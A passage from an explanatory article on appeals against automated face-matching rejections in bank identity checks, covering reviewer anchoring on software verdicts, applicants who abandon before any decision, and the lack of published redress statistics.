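If reviewers saw the software's verdict, they would wrongly refuse more than twice as many genuine people a second time. They would also stop 79 more fraudulent applicants, so a bank might not consider this a fault. Both rows are probably optimistic, because the genuine people whom software rejects tend to have poor or old pictures, which people also struggle to compare.

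Reviewers' judgements would be more independent of the automated result if they compared the faces before seeing it. Evidence suggests that independent judgements are worth combining. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that one trained examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. NIST requires trusted referees to receive a summary of any failed fraud checks, which they need to judge the risk, but they could read it after comparing the faces.

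If the software wrongly rejects an applicant based on a dark selfie and a faded ID photo, even an independent reviewer is unlikely to correct the mistake using the same images. The reviewer will need to see a new document or speak to the applicant.

### People who never appeal

An applicant can use all these rights only if she knows she has been refused and decides to challenge the refusal. If she gives up after the app rejects her third photograph, she may never receive a decision, so she gets no notice and has nothing to appeal.

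In the earlier example of 1,000 genuine applicants, 60 left after the software rejected their pictures and 40 received a refusal. If half of those 40 appeal and reviewers accept 18 of the 20, the bank can report that 90% of appeals succeed, but it has helped only 18 of the 100 people the software turned away. A prompt on the failure screen offering a video call or branch appointment would reach all 100, including those who would never write a complaint.

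No bank or identity vendor appears to publish regular figures on how many rejected applicants ask for a review and how many succeed. The UK's ombudsman publishes its decisions and the share of complaints it upholds, but doesn't report failed identity checks separately. NIST requires providers to assess their redress processes but doesn't require them to publish the results.

The share of appeals that succeed would be hard to interpret on its own. A high rate may mean that the software rejects many genuine applicants, or that only applicants with strong evidence appeal. A low rate may mean that the rejections were right, or that reviewers defer to the software. Firms would also need to publish the number of failed checks, abandoned applications and requests for review, and have a second reviewer recheck a sample of failed appeals.
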